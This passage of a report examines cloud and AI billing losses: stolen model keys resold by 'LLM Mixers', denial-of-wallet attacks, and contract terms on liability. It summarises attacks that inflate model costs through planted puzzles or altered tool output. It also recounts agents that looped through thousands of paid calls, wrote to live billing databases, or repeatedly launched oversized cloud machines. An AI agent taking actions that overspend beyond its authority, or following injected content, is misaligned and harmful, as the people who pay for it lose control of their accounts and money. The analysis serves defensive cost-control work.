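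By the winter of 2025–26, the work had become specialized. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports on research by Pillar Security, whose decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January. One part of the operation scanned the internet for AI servers without proper login checks, another tested the servers it found, and a website called silver.inc then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Attackers began trying exposed servers within hours after the servers appeared in search engines for internet-connected machines.

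Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant published the most detailed findings on 2 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, they saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organizations lost $1 million before cutting off the thieves. Google doesn't name the victims, and Mandiant sells help with such incidents. But Mandiant worked on these cases directly, so its figures are probably more reliable than forum posts.

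The researchers call the resellers "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Help Net Security reports that one supplier of Jet Night's stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

A reseller that doesn't pay for tokens can offer unlimited use, and its subscribers have no reason to economize, so the victim can lose far more than the thieves earn. At Jet Night's price, a service with 1,000 subscribers would take in $60,000 a month, about half of what Jet Night's supplier cost the victim per hour.

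Other evidence suggests growing demand. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Google found sellers offering access at discounts of up to 97%, some with free replacement if the provider blocks the account. According to @IT, the average price of AI accounts on the criminal forums that Google monitors more than doubled during 2026. Resellers have to replace keys often because they lose access whenever a victim notices. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) that his team saw only a few such incidents early in the year and now sees a real ecosystem.

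Mandiant found that most professional thieves had a stolen cloud credential, such as the key to a service account, which is more powerful than a model key. In several cases the victim had no AI services switched on and the thieves used the stolen access to enable them, so a company that doesn't use AI models can still receive a bill for them. Some thieves also created their own accounts so that they could return, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Revoking the original credential would not remove such an account.

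### What would have limited each loss

The table estimates what each safeguard would have done in the four best-documented thefts. The quota column assumes that limits hold spending to $10 an hour and that each theft ends when it actually did. The Australian row assumes a ten-hour night, and the solo developer's row assumes 30 hours of theft, the length of the reporting delay. The last column uses the ten-minute delay that Google states for project caps in AI Studio.

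| Theft | Key restricted to its original purpose | Short-lived credentials for Gemini | Quota worth $10 an hour | $50 of prepaid credit, no auto-recharge | $50 cap set by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, about $14,000 | $0 | $0 | At most $20 | About $50 | About $2,050 |
| Solo developer, $15,400 | $0 | $0 | About $300 | About $50 | $50 plus ten minutes of use |
| Mexico, $82,314 | $0 if the key was for another service, otherwise no effect | About $1,715 for each one-hour credential | About $480 | About $50 | About $340 |
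| Australia, about $18,400 | No effect | No effect | About $100 | About $50 | About $360 |

Restricting a key is free and would have completely prevented two of the four losses. Google lets customers limit a key to certain APIs, websites, apps or IP addresses. Website limits are weak because, as Leon and Lúcio both point out, a thief can fake the website name in a request. An IP address limit works well for a key that only the company's own server uses. The limit has to be on the key itself, because a firewall around the company's tools doesn't stop someone from calling Google directly.

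**Short-lived credentials.** A program can use a credential that expires, often within an hour or so, and request a new one when needed. A thief who copies one loses access when it expires. Dan Moore of the identity software company FusionAuth recommends them to IT Brew's readers in place of permanent keys. If Google had accepted only short-lived credentials for Gemini, the Brazilian and solo developer's old keys would not have worked there.

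A thief who spends as fast as Jet Night's supplier did can still run up a large bill in an hour. Expiring credentials also fail if the thief can get new ones. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker with a permanent access key used the account to get temporary credentials and wider permissions. In Davies's case, the published app would have fetched a new credential for each visitor, including the attacker, so Davies needed to put a login on the app.

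Quotas do very well in the table, but Morin warns that a thief who keeps usage low may go unnoticed. At $10 an hour, a theft would cost $7,200 over 30 days. Quotas work best with alerts, because noticing a theft a day late at that rate costs only $240.

A quota on requests is much weaker than one on tokens because the cost of a request varies widely. The Brazilian theft involved about 594,000 calls at around 2.4 cents each, while Jet Night's supplier made a similar number at nearly $2 each. The attacker in the CrowdStrike case sent almost 200,000 requests across several models and regions in two minutes before rate limits slowed the traffic. A thief with administrative access may also be able to raise the quota. @IT describes an intruder who used Google's quota system to request more graphics processors for machines that ran at the victim's expense.

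A small prepaid balance limits all four losses to roughly the same amount, however the thief got in. It suits the tire shop and Davies's small app best. A company that spends $50,000 a month on models would need a large balance or auto-recharge, and a thief could use either.

Unlike Davies's assigned ceiling, a cap set by the customer does not rise as the thief spends. But with a ten-minute delay in enforcement, the Brazilian shop would have lost about $2,000 at $200 a minute, even with a $50 cap. AI Studio probably offered such a cap by then, since a Google support agent sent Lúcio a link to one after the attack. For a key that should never call Gemini, restricting which APIs it can call is much better than a cap.

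None of these limits is reliable if a thief can use the stolen credential to change it. Someone who can enable services and create keys may also be able to lift a cap. Companies should therefore keep billing and quota permissions out of the accounts that run their programs, and report every newly enabled AI service to someone who can switch it off.

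## Loops and denial-of-wallet attacks

A bill can also run out of control without a stolen key. A faulty program can repeat a paid task all night under its owner's credential. A stranger can send thousands of ordinary requests to a public website, whose owner pays for the work each request causes. In both cases, an action that costs little triggers many billed operations. Security researchers call the deliberate version denial of wallet, an attack that makes the victim pay for large amounts of metered use.

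### How a cheap trigger becomes a large bill

Accidents and attacks follow the same formula:

**hourly cost = triggers per hour × operations per trigger × price per operation**

A trigger is whatever starts the work, such as a page request, an uploaded file or a bad record in a ledger. An operation is anything the provider charges for, such as a function run, a file write or a call to an AI model.

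Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, measured a typical example on AWS Lambda. Their function shrinks an uploaded photo to a thumbnail. With 512 MB of memory, it took about 2.95 seconds for a large photo. At AWS's current list prices, one run costs:

- running time: 0.5 GB × 2.95 seconds × $0.0000166667 = $0.0000246
- the request itself: $0.0000002

The total is $0.0000248 per photo, so a site that receives 10,000 photos an hour pays about 25 cents an hour. If a developer changes the function so that it also makes five calls to an AI model for captions, at one cent each, the same 10,000 photos cost 10,000 × 5 × $0.01 = $500 an hour. Uploading a photo costs the visitor no more than before, but the owner pays about 2,000 times as much.

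### What a concurrency limit bounds

A concurrency limit is a quota on how many copies of a function can run at once. It bounds the number of runs:

**most runs per hour = concurrency limit × 3,600 ÷ seconds per run**

The table applies this to a version of the photo function that makes one model call per run, assuming each run still takes 2.95 seconds. AWS's default limit is 1,000 concurrent runs across all of an account's functions in one region, though new accounts may start lower.

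| Concurrency limit | Most runs per hour | Lambda charge per hour | Model calls per hour, at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24,400 | $0.60 | $244 |
| 1,000 | 1.22 million | $30 | $12,200 |

The limit works well for the Lambda charge, because twenty copies with half a gigabyte each can't use more than ten gigabytes of memory at any moment, however many requests arrive. It works much less well for the model calls, because shorter runs allow more calls per hour. If each run took half a second, the limit of 20 would allow 144,000 calls an hour, or $1,440.

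A low limit also delays or turns away real customers. Twenty copies can process about seven large photos a second. If more arrive, Lambda retries the waiting uploads for up to six hours, so a short rush only delays thumbnails. Visitors waiting for a web page get an error instead. A background function can therefore have a much tighter limit than one that serves a checkout page.

### Functions that trigger themselves

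In the best-known accidental loop on Lambda, a function runs whenever someone adds a file to a storage bucket and saves its result in the same bucket, so each saved file triggers another run. Kelly and colleagues avoided this in their test by saving thumbnails in a second bucket.

A loop that saves one file per run is fairly cheap. With the smallest photos in that test, each run took about 0.24 seconds, so the loop could run about 15,000 times an hour. It would cost about 11 cents an hour, or $77 over 30 days, including the $5 that AWS charges per million file writes.

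If the function saves two files each time, perhaps a thumbnail and a medium-sized copy, the number of runs doubles every quarter of a second. After ten rounds, about two and a half seconds, it reaches the default limit of 1,000 copies. From then on the hourly cost could reach:

- running time: $30
- 15 million function requests: $3
- 30 million file writes: $149

That comes to about $182 an hour, or $4,400 a day, though the storage service's limits would probably keep it somewhat lower. Most of the cost comes from the file writes, so the developer might look at the Lambda charges and miss the larger expense.

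Since 2023 AWS has checked for such loops automatically. Lambda passes a marker with each event, and when the marker shows that a function has run about 16 times in one chain, Lambda stops the next run and AWS notifies the customer. If AWS counts each branch of the doubling loop separately, the loop would run about 65,000 times before the last branch stopped, at a cost of less than a dollar. Customers who use recursion on purpose can turn the check off for individual functions.

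The check covers loops that pass through AWS's file storage and two of its messaging services. If a loop passes through an outside company's system, the marker can get lost, and each run then looks like the start of a new chain. Setting the function's concurrency limit to zero stops such a loop faster than finding and fixing the fault.

### The accounting agent

An AI agent can get into a loop even when its components are connected correctly, because the model chooses each step. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from a Mandiant report in which an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted active business transactions.

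Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent reconciled ledger anomalies for a global financial services company. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to correct the record. Churchill runs a consultancy that operates its own agents and is retelling Mandiant's case, so his article isn't independent confirmation. Mandiant doesn't name the company.

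Here the formula has one trigger, 15,000 operations and an average price of about $3.33 per operation, which is very high for a model call. At $5 per million input tokens, $3.33 pays for about 667,000 tokens, so each call must have included an enormous amount of text, or the total must have included other paid services. The agent also made more than four calls a second, although large model calls usually take much longer than a quarter of a second. It was probably making many calls in parallel, in which case stopping one stuck process might not have stopped the others.

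Churchill recommends a ceiling checked before each paid call. If the agent had stopped after 200 calls, the loss would have been about $667. The number is hard to choose because a busy month-end might legitimately require 300 calls.

A limit on repeated failures seems better suited to this case. If the agent had been forced to stop after three failed attempts at the same record, it would have spent about $10. A healthy run would rarely reach that limit, however large the ledger. A spending limit is still needed, because an agent can also waste money on calls that succeed.

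The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, which Churchill considers more authority than the job required. A spending limit would have reduced the number of attempts, but the first few could still have changed live data. He suggests that such an agent propose corrections and that a person or a second check apply them.

### The agent that scanned DN42

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, a user called JertLinc3522 introduced itself there as a friendly AI agent and asked to join and index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes what followed from a member's point of view. The agent said its owner's AWS key would expire the next week. The members told it to read the registration guide.

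According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, the agent eventually submitted a plan to scan at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case of failure. It started five virtual machines for this, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GB of memory. Cross says a rented server costing $5 to $10 a month would have been enough.

The owner shut the agent down after about 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30. AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

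The five machines account for about 4% of the bill. At the Northern Virginia list price of about $2.15 an hour each, they cost about $259 a day. Cross attributes most of the rest to repeated deployment. Whenever setup failed partway, the agent ran the same deployment template again, which created more machines and load balancers (services that distribute traffic among machines) while the earlier ones kept running.

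This explanation fits the size of the bill, since about 126 such machines running all day would cost that much. The source of the explanation is less clear, because Cross credits the operator's own account but identifies the operator as Lan Tian, who was a member of the network and not the agent's owner.

Traffic could have cost even more. At 20 gigabits a second, the agent would have sent 9,000 gigabytes an hour. AWS's list prices for traffic to the internet fall from about 9 cents a gigabyte to 5 cents for very large volumes, so an hour at full speed would have cost between $450 and $810. The whole bill averaged $272 an hour, which suggests the scan never ran at full speed for long.

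Once the members understood what the agent was doing, some of them set out to waste its owner's money, which turned the accident into something like an attack. Lan Tian describes attempts to use up the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, to make it calculate how long a scan of an enormous block of addresses would take, and to lead it into a "tarpit", a website that feeds worthless text to AI programs. The members spent almost nothing on these messages, while the agent's owner paid for every reply. If Cross is right about the repeated deployments, the pranks added only a small part of the bill, but a more determined group could have added much more.

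Cross presents the agent's persistence as resistance to shutdown. That seems overstated, since the people arguing with it couldn't shut it down and the owner apparently did so easily. His more practical point is that even a better agent would still have needed a spending ceiling outside its control.

A more careful agent might still have saved most of the money by deleting what the previous attempt had created before repeating a failed deployment, or by listing the running machines to see whether five were already there. Many deployment tools can do this cleanup automatically. The expiring AWS key was the only limit in place, and it was far too loose. If the agent had continued at $272 an hour for a week, the bill would have been about $45,700.

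It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most enterprises running AI agents had at least one agent incident in the previous year, and that more than a third involved direct financial loss. His wording doesn't make clear whether that is a third of the incidents or of the enterprises. Incidents can include leaked data or deleted files, so these figures don't measure runaway spending.

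### From denial of service to denial of wallet

An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a website so much traffic that it stops working. A cloud-hosted site that adds capacity automatically may stay online through the attack and leave its owner with the bill. In November 2008 the security writer Christofer Hoff called this "economic denial of sustainability". *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann et al., 2025) treats the term as the origin of the later research.

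Kelly and colleagues applied the idea to serverless computing, where the provider manages the machines and the customer pays for each function run, as on AWS Lambda. They define denial of wallet as the intentional, mass and continual use of such functions that exhausts the victim's finances. In 2021 they knew of no publicly reported attack, so they used known denial-of-service methods to work out what one might look like.

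The motive for a denial-of-wallet attack is less obvious than the motive for stealing a key. A thief gets free use of a model or something to sell, while someone who floods a photo function gains nothing except the victim's loss. Kelly and colleagues therefore compare the attack to sabotage. In their example, a company sends fake traffic to a competing start-up, which pays higher bills and may also borrow money or hire staff because it mistakes the traffic for growth. When the traffic stops, the start-up could lose far more from those decisions than from its cloud bill.

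Unwanted requests can run up a bill even without an attacker. In 2024, Maciej Pocwierz created an empty storage bucket on AWS whose name happened to match a placeholder in a widely used program (Willison, 2024). Copies of the program tried to write files to it, and the bucket received 100 million requests in a day. AWS rejected the requests because they lacked valid credentials, but still charged Pocwierz for them.

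At $5 per million, the requests alone would cost $500. Dorsett and colleagues put the cost of this kind of flood at up to $1,300 a day, so there must have been other charges. Anyone who knew a bucket's name could have caused the same bill on purpose. AWS refunded Pocwierz, agreed that customers shouldn't pay for such requests, and stopped charging for them a few weeks later.

That correction removed one operation from the formula. Many others remain, because a public website has to accept requests from strangers. The 60,000 requests to Jesse Davies's app, described in the previous section, worked in much the same way, whatever the sender's intent.

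#### Ways to raise each part of the formula

Dorsett and colleagues use three attack types from earlier work by Mileski and Mihajloska. A "blast" sends a huge number of requests in a short time, a "continual inconspicuous" attack sends a few at a time for weeks or months, and a "background chained" attack triggers a function that sets off several others. Kelly and colleagues add ways to make each run more expensive. The table groups the methods by the part of the cost they raise.

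| What rises | Method | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per hour | A flood of requests | Rate limits, concurrency limits |
| Number of hours | A small, steady stream that looks like visitors | A monthly cap, a review of unusual growth |
| Operations per trigger | A request that sets off a chain of functions | Limits on each function in the chain |
| Price per operation | Very large photos, or text designed to be slow to process | Limits on input size and running time |

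Photo size alone can greatly increase processing costs. Kelly and colleagues uploaded test images of five sizes, five times each. The average running time rose from 0.24 seconds for an image 540 pixels wide to 9.89 seconds for one 8,640 pixels wide, so the largest image cost about 40 times as much to process.

Some programs search text for patterns with methods that take exponentially longer on certain inputs, so a short message can keep a function running until it reaches its time limit. If that limit is five minutes, one run of a 512 MB function costs a quarter of a cent, about 100 times as much as processing a large photo.

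### Kelly and colleagues' experiment

To avoid paying for an attack on a real cloud account, the researchers connected four desktop computers in a private network. One was the target and ran OpenFaaS, a free system for running functions on one's own machines. The other three could send requests while changing their network addresses, so that they looked like many different computers. A separate program used the number of runs and the running time to calculate what AWS, Google, Microsoft and IBM would have charged.

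In the first test, one attacking machine ran Low Orbit Ion Cannon, a flooding tool, for an hour and caused more than 130,000 function runs. The researchers then switched on a filter that limited how many requests one address could send, which contained the damage. They conclude that a single machine can't do serious harm to a properly protected site.

The prices support this even without the filter. Those 130,000 runs would have cost a little over $3 if they had used the photo function. Serverless functions are so cheap that an attacker needs either a great many requests or a function that triggers something more expensive.

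The researchers therefore calculated the cost of a larger, slower attack. They assumed 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour to the photo function, which is one request every 1.8 seconds. The victim's bill came to roughly $40,000 after one month and $400,000 to $500,000 after a year. With 10,000 machines, the yearly damage would take only a month. The first figure holds up at current prices:

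- requests in 30 days: 1,000 × 2,000 × 720 hours = 1.44 billion
- cost on AWS: 1.44 billion × $0.0000248 = about $35,700

The calculation leaves out the concurrency limit. The machines send about 556 requests a second, and each run takes 2.95 seconds, so about 1,640 copies would have to run at once. With the default limit of 1,000, AWS would refuse nearly four in ten requests, and the month would cost about $21,800. Some of the refused requests would come from real customers, so the attack would also be a denial of service.

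The 2.95 seconds is probably too high for the phone photos the researchers had in mind. They measured it with an image 4,320 pixels square, which has about 50% more pixels than the iPhone X photo they cite. An iPhone X photo would take around two seconds, which lowers the monthly cost to about $25,000.

However, they counted only the cost of running the function. If each photo is 3 MB and the site keeps the originals, 1.44 billion uploads would take up more than four million gigabytes. At around two cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost over $85,000 a month until someone deleted the photos. Limiting how long the function runs would not reduce that charge.

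The victim would also receive well over a gigabyte of photos every second, which a real company would probably notice. The $40,000 figure is therefore better evidence of how costs add up than of what an attacker could do unseen. A small firm could more plausibly overlook a tenth of the traffic, and would pay about $3,600 a month for the function at current prices.

### Why defenses against denial of service can miss it

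The usual defense against a flood is a rate limit per network address. If a site allows each address 100 requests in five minutes, it would refuse some requests from the machines in the calculation above, which each send 167 in that time. The attacker could still send the same total by using 1,667 machines at 100 requests each.

A lower limit makes the attack harder to organize, but it affects real visitors sooner. With a limit of 20 requests per address in five minutes, the attacker would need about 8,300 machines. But 200 employees in an office often share one network address, and they would exceed the limit if one in ten sent more than one request in that time, which can happen when each loads a single web page.

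Some systems adjust their limits to recent traffic. Kelly and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can increase traffic slowly enough that the limits rise with it. If a system treats growth of 5% a week as normal, the attacker can raise traffic to more than three and a half times its original level in six months without exceeding the limit.

Defenses against denial of service detect overload, but a serverless site under attack may show no sign of it because the provider adds capacity as requests arrive. Each request is also valid on its own. For example, a fake user might create an account and upload a profile picture, both of which the site is designed to allow.

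A denial-of-wallet attacker has to avoid financial reviews more than firewalls. Kelly and colleagues reason that an attack of one to six months would do the most damage, because a longer one is likely to be discovered when the company reviews its finances. A shop could check for attacks by tracking its cloud cost per sale. Imitating a visitor's clicks costs an attacker little, but imitating a purchase requires spending money, so fake traffic raises the cost per sale even when it looks normal. This check doesn't help a free service, where most real users never pay.

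### How well detection works

Several research groups have built systems that look for denial-of-wallet traffic automatically. Dorsett and colleagues reviewed ten studies and describe these results:

| System | What it examines | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gringotts (2022) | Processor use, memory and running time of each function | Over 95.75% accuracy, 1.86 seconds to detect |
| DoWNet (2024) | Requests converted into heatmap images | 97.98% accuracy |
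| FODWNN-DoWAD (2025) | Patterns in traffic over time and frequency | 99.05% accuracy |
| Ben-Shimol and colleagues (2025) | The provider's own logs and monitoring data | False alarm rate of 0.003 |

Gringotts works much faster than budget alerts. At $1,715 an hour, the rate in the Mexican key theft, a thief would spend less than a dollar in the 1.86 seconds Gringotts takes to detect an attack, though detection alone wouldn't stop the spending. Gringotts added less than 1.1% to the running cost of the functions it monitored.

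The accuracy figures deserve more caution. Because companies rarely publish data about such attacks, researchers have relied heavily on synthetic traffic, often from DoWTS, a simulator that Kelly, Glavin and Barrett also built. Ben-Shimol and colleagues tested their system with simulated attacks on two open-source applications running on AWS. Dorsett and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data can't fully reproduce the variety of real traffic. A system that learned to separate simulated attackers from simulated customers may have learned patterns specific to the simulator.

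High accuracy can also be nearly useless when attacks are rare. Suppose a site receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 come from an attacker, and a detector judges 98% of each kind correctly:

- attacker's requests it catches: 980
- real customers' requests it flags: 19,980

Fewer than one in twenty flagged requests would come from the attacker. If the site blocked everything flagged, it would turn away almost 20,000 legitimate requests to stop 980 malicious ones, and those 980 would have cost about two and a half cents with the photo function. Blocking individual requests makes sense only if the attack accounts for much of the traffic or each request is expensive.

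A false alarm rate of 0.003 is much better, but the number of false alarms still depends on what the system checks. If it checked each request in the same example, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day. If it checked each of 50 functions once an hour, it would raise between three and four a day, which one person could investigate.

Companies may not be looking for these attacks. Dorsett and colleagues report on a survey of cybersecurity and network professionals in Australia. All of them had heard of distributed denial of service, but 13.6% were familiar with denial of wallet, and none could confirm whether their organization had ever been a victim. Among organizations that ran serverless functions, 64% didn't assess the financial risk. The percentages would fit a sample of only 22 people, so they are weak evidence about the industry. Still, they suggest one reason researchers have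 so few real cases to study.

The simpler defenses also have drawbacks. A three-second time limit on the photo function would stop processing of the largest image in the test after less than a third of its normal running time. But real customers with very good cameras would also get no thumbnail, and the site would still pay for three seconds of work. Refusing oversized files before the function starts is cheaper and gives the customer a clear explanation.

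### Inflating the cost of a model or an agent

AI models make denial of wallet easier because a single request can be expensive and the user can influence how much text the model produces. Some users are just freeloading. Help Net Security reports that people have manipulated customer support chatbots into unrelated work, such as writing code, at the company's expense.

Suppose a support chatbot normally reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a reply costs 2.25 cents. If someone gets it to write 50,000 tokens, the reply costs $1.26, or 56 times as much. A maximum of 1,000 output tokens would limit the cost to 3.5 cents, and most customers asking about a delivery would never notice the limit.

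Attackers can also run up a bill through material that the model reads. Providers charge for the hidden text in which reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated puzzles in documents that a model consulted while answering a question. The model used tokens on the puzzles but still gave a suitable answer, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack. In tests, models took up to 18 times as long on one set of questions and up to 46 times as long on another.

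The attacker here could be anyone who can edit a web page that the company's system reads, and the company's customers are innocent. Limiting requests per customer would therefore not find the source. A limit on reasoning tokens would contain the cost, but if it is low, the model may fail on hard but legitimate questions.

#### Why agents multiply the cost

With agents, the number of calls can grow as well as their length, and each call usually resends the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the total input after *n* steps is:

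**2,000 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

Five steps use 30,000 input tokens, which cost 15 cents at $5 per million. Fifty steps use 2.55 million, which cost $12.75. Ten times as many steps cost 85 times as much, before any discount for repeated text. Capping the output of each call does little to limit this growth, since each answer can be short.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that alters the text a tool returns to an agent so that the agent calls the tool many more times before finishing. The task still ends with a correct result. In the paper's tests, single tasks grew to more than 60,000 tokens, and costs rose by up to 658 times. An agent that uses only its own company's tools faces much less risk than one that connects to third-party servers.

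Besides setting limits, a company can watch for unusual patterns. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) advises security teams to log which tools an agent uses and in what order, and to send an alert when the ratio of input to output tokens suddenly changes. The accounting agent would probably have stood out in the tool logs, since it returned to the same failed step thousands of times.

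The ratio is a less reliable signal because it also changes when a customer uploads a long contract or asks for a detailed report, so an agent that works on varied tasks will set off many false alarms. Cost has the same problem. Avilla's market report was legitimate work, but it finished at about eighteen times its first budget, and a system that stopped any task at ten times its expected cost might have flagged it as an attack.

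Pausing a task is usually better than ending it, as long as the agent can resume from where it stopped. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of someone's time. It may stop an overnight agent until morning, but that is still much cheaper than the accounting agent's hour.

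## Who owes the bill

Under the agreement accepted at sign-up, the customer usually owes the whole bill, even if a thief or a faulty agent ran it up. Providers reduce or cancel some bills as a favor, sometimes after months, and a customer who refuses to pay in the meantime can lose access to everything in the account.

### Use under the customer's account

AWS has the most explicit clause. Its customer agreement, last updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), makes the customer responsible for all activity under the account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", except activity that AWS caused by breaching the agreement. A customer whose key was stolen would find that exception hard to use, because AWS promises reasonable measures to help secure the customer's content but does not promise to detect stolen keys.

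Google's terms lead to the same result. The October 2025 version (Google Cloud, 2025) makes the customer responsible for the security of its passwords, "including any keys for Google APIs", and for "any use of its Account". The customer must also make reasonable efforts to stop unauthorized use and report it promptly.

OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers "responsible for all activities that occur under your account". The version for US government buyers (OpenAI, 2026) uses nearly the same words and also requires customers to report unauthorized access promptly.

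Microsoft's wording leaves a little more room for argument. Its Online Subscription Agreement, a 2019 text still on its website in September 2026, requires customers to keep their credentials confidential and promptly report any misuse. Pay-as-you-go customers pay for "actual usage", which would normally include a thief's usage, but the clause on credentials doesn't settle the point as AWS's does. Microsoft's separate Customer Agreement, in a reseller's copy, makes the customer responsible for any use of Microsoft's products that breaks the agreement. That clause is about end users, though, and a customer could argue that a thief isn't one of them.

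The clauses on billing disputes give customers limited help. Google gives credit for "billing inaccuracies" that are its fault, but in a typical key theft the bill is accurate because the thief really made every call. Google also determines usage with its own measurement tools, so a customer who doubts the count needs separate records, such as request logs.

The limits on liability don't protect the customer either. An older version of Google Cloud's terms limits most damages either side can claim to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, but exempts payment obligations. AWS's terms do the same. Under the Google terms, the Mexican developers, who normally spent $180 a month, could recover at most about $2,160, but the limit wouldn't reduce their $82,314 bill.

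### The argument over shared responsibility

When the developers asked Google for relief, a representative cited the shared responsibility model, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). Under that model, the provider secures the infrastructure, and customers protect their keys and set up safeguards against misuse.

This division makes sense because a valid key is often the only evidence a provider has that a request is legitimate, and only the customer decides where to store the key and what it may do. The provider has also paid to serve the requests, and large models are expensive to run. If providers always absorbed the loss, customers would have less reason to restrict their keys. Some might run an expensive job and then falsely claim that their key was stolen, which a provider would often struggle to disprove.

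One of the developers replied on Reddit that their jump in spending "is obvious abuse" and that providers should protect customers against such extreme changes. The provider is better placed to notice such a jump because it counts the usage. Google's terms allow it to suspend service immediately if it suspects unauthorized access, so it had the right to stop the theft.

If Google had paused the developers' API once they had spent $1,800, ten times their normal monthly bill, the bill would have come to roughly $2,100. This assumes the same ten-minute delay as Google's AI Studio caps.

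Like any cap, a pause could also shut out new users of an app that becomes popular overnight, but Google could ask the owner to confirm the spending. A legitimate customer might lose a few hours of service, while a victim would avoid most of the bill. That seems a reasonable trade for a company that has long spent $180 a month.

The shared responsibility model describes who should secure what, but it doesn't imply that the customer should pay for every hour that a theft continues after the provider could easily have noticed it. It would be fairer to charge the customer for the leak and the early usage, and leave the rest to the provider. AWS's new spend limits seem to divide the cost roughly this way, but Google's caps don't.

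Google's argument is weakest for the old Maps keys it told developers to publish, though the Mexican key may not have been one of them.

The agreements protect the provider's money more than the customer's. AWS and Google may both charge a customer more often if they suspect fraud or expect not to be paid, so they can collect a suspicious bill sooner. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks contract changes, found that since September 2026 Google may also suspend customers who pay by bank transfer if it reasonably decides that they might not pay, even before they miss a payment. Google could already require customers it considers risky to buy credit in advance.

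### Refunds, reductions and refusals

Since the agreements rarely entitle a victim to a refund, the outcome depends largely on the provider's goodwill. These are the results in six cases, including two from earlier sections:

| Customer | Cause | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican developers | Stolen key | $82,314 | No reduction by 5 March 2026 |
| Owner of a 2018 Maps key | Stolen key | $19,522 | Google approved a full adjustment but hadn't applied it by 10 September 2026 |
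| A student | A training job that the student started | £11,550 | Google reduced the bill to £2,888 |
| A hacked Microsoft customer | Stolen account | Over $50,000 | Microsoft refused a refund |
| Owner of the DN42 agent | Repeated deployments | $6,531 | AWS reduced the bill to $1,894 |
| Jesse Davies | Attack on a public app | About $18,400 | Google reportedly waived the charges |

These cases show that the cause of a bill is a poor guide to the outcome. The student had 75% of the bill canceled despite having authorized the expensive job, while the Mexican developers, who had authorized nothing, were still waiting three weeks after the theft. The cases don't show how often providers forgive bills, because most come from customers' own reports, and someone who gets a quick refund has little reason to write about it.

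Lyahn Wang, a third-year economics and management student, describes a runaway bill in *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend Became a £11,550 Google*. Wang trained a model on the couple's chat history as a birthday present and expected the job to cost $150 to $200, which $300 of free credit would have covered. A £5 budget alert arrived hours after Wang had discovered the charge. Google credited part of the bill as a gesture of goodwill and said its decision was final. The remaining £2,888 was about 16 months of Wang's disposable income.

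The owner of the Maps key got a better result but waited much longer. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, the owner reports that support staff repeatedly asked for "5 to 7 more business days". Google approved the full adjustment on 24 August, more than two months after the theft. Seventeen days later, it still had no date for applying it. The approval would fit with Google's earlier decision to treat the Maps problem as a bug, but the thread doesn't include Google's reasons.

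The delay cost this customer more because they had bought Google Cloud through a reseller, IPLAN. Google took the $19,000 from IPLAN's credit line while the case was still open, and IPLAN then told the customer to accept a payment plan. When a customer buys through a reseller, the customer owes the reseller and the reseller owes Google, so a promise from Google's support staff doesn't by itself stop the reseller from collecting.

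Resellers of Microsoft's services can face the same pressure. Microsoft advises them to ask for prepayment where necessary, to avoid accepting prepaid cards because the balance might not cover the purchases, and to suspend non-paying customers until they pay.

In the case that Microsoft refused, an attacker took over a customer's account in November 2022 and created many resources in three days. Chris (2023), in *Azure compromised account*, says Microsoft cited its policy on non-payment, fraud and misuse, and argues that the policy has nothing to do with resources created without the customer's knowledge. In the policy's current version, Microsoft recommends reviewing a customer's sign-ins and payment history for suspicious activity, then repairing compromised identities and resources. This is useful security advice, but it doesn't answer Chris's question about who should pay.

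### Why a chargeback doesn't end the debt

Some victims try to reverse a card payment by asking their bank for a chargeback. The bank uses the card network's rules to decide whether the payment stands. It does not decide what the customer owes under the provider's agreement. If the customer wins, the provider returns the money and its invoice becomes unpaid.

A stolen key also gives the owner a weaker chargeback claim than a stolen card does. The thief never used the card, and the owner had agreed to let Google or AWS charge it for usage. The provider can therefore tell the bank that the charges were for real usage under that agreement.

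Canceling or freezing the card has a similar effect. Another victim in the Maps key thread reports £14,500 of Gemini usage in one day, of which Google had already collected £8,500. The victim froze the card, and Google kept trying to charge £5,000 every few hours, six times in one day. The bank granted part of a chargeback. Neither the freeze nor the chargeback canceled the remaining £6,000, which Google could still pursue.

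If the charge to the default card fails, AWS may charge any other valid payment method on the account. The providers can then add late charges, suspend the account and eventually end the agreement:

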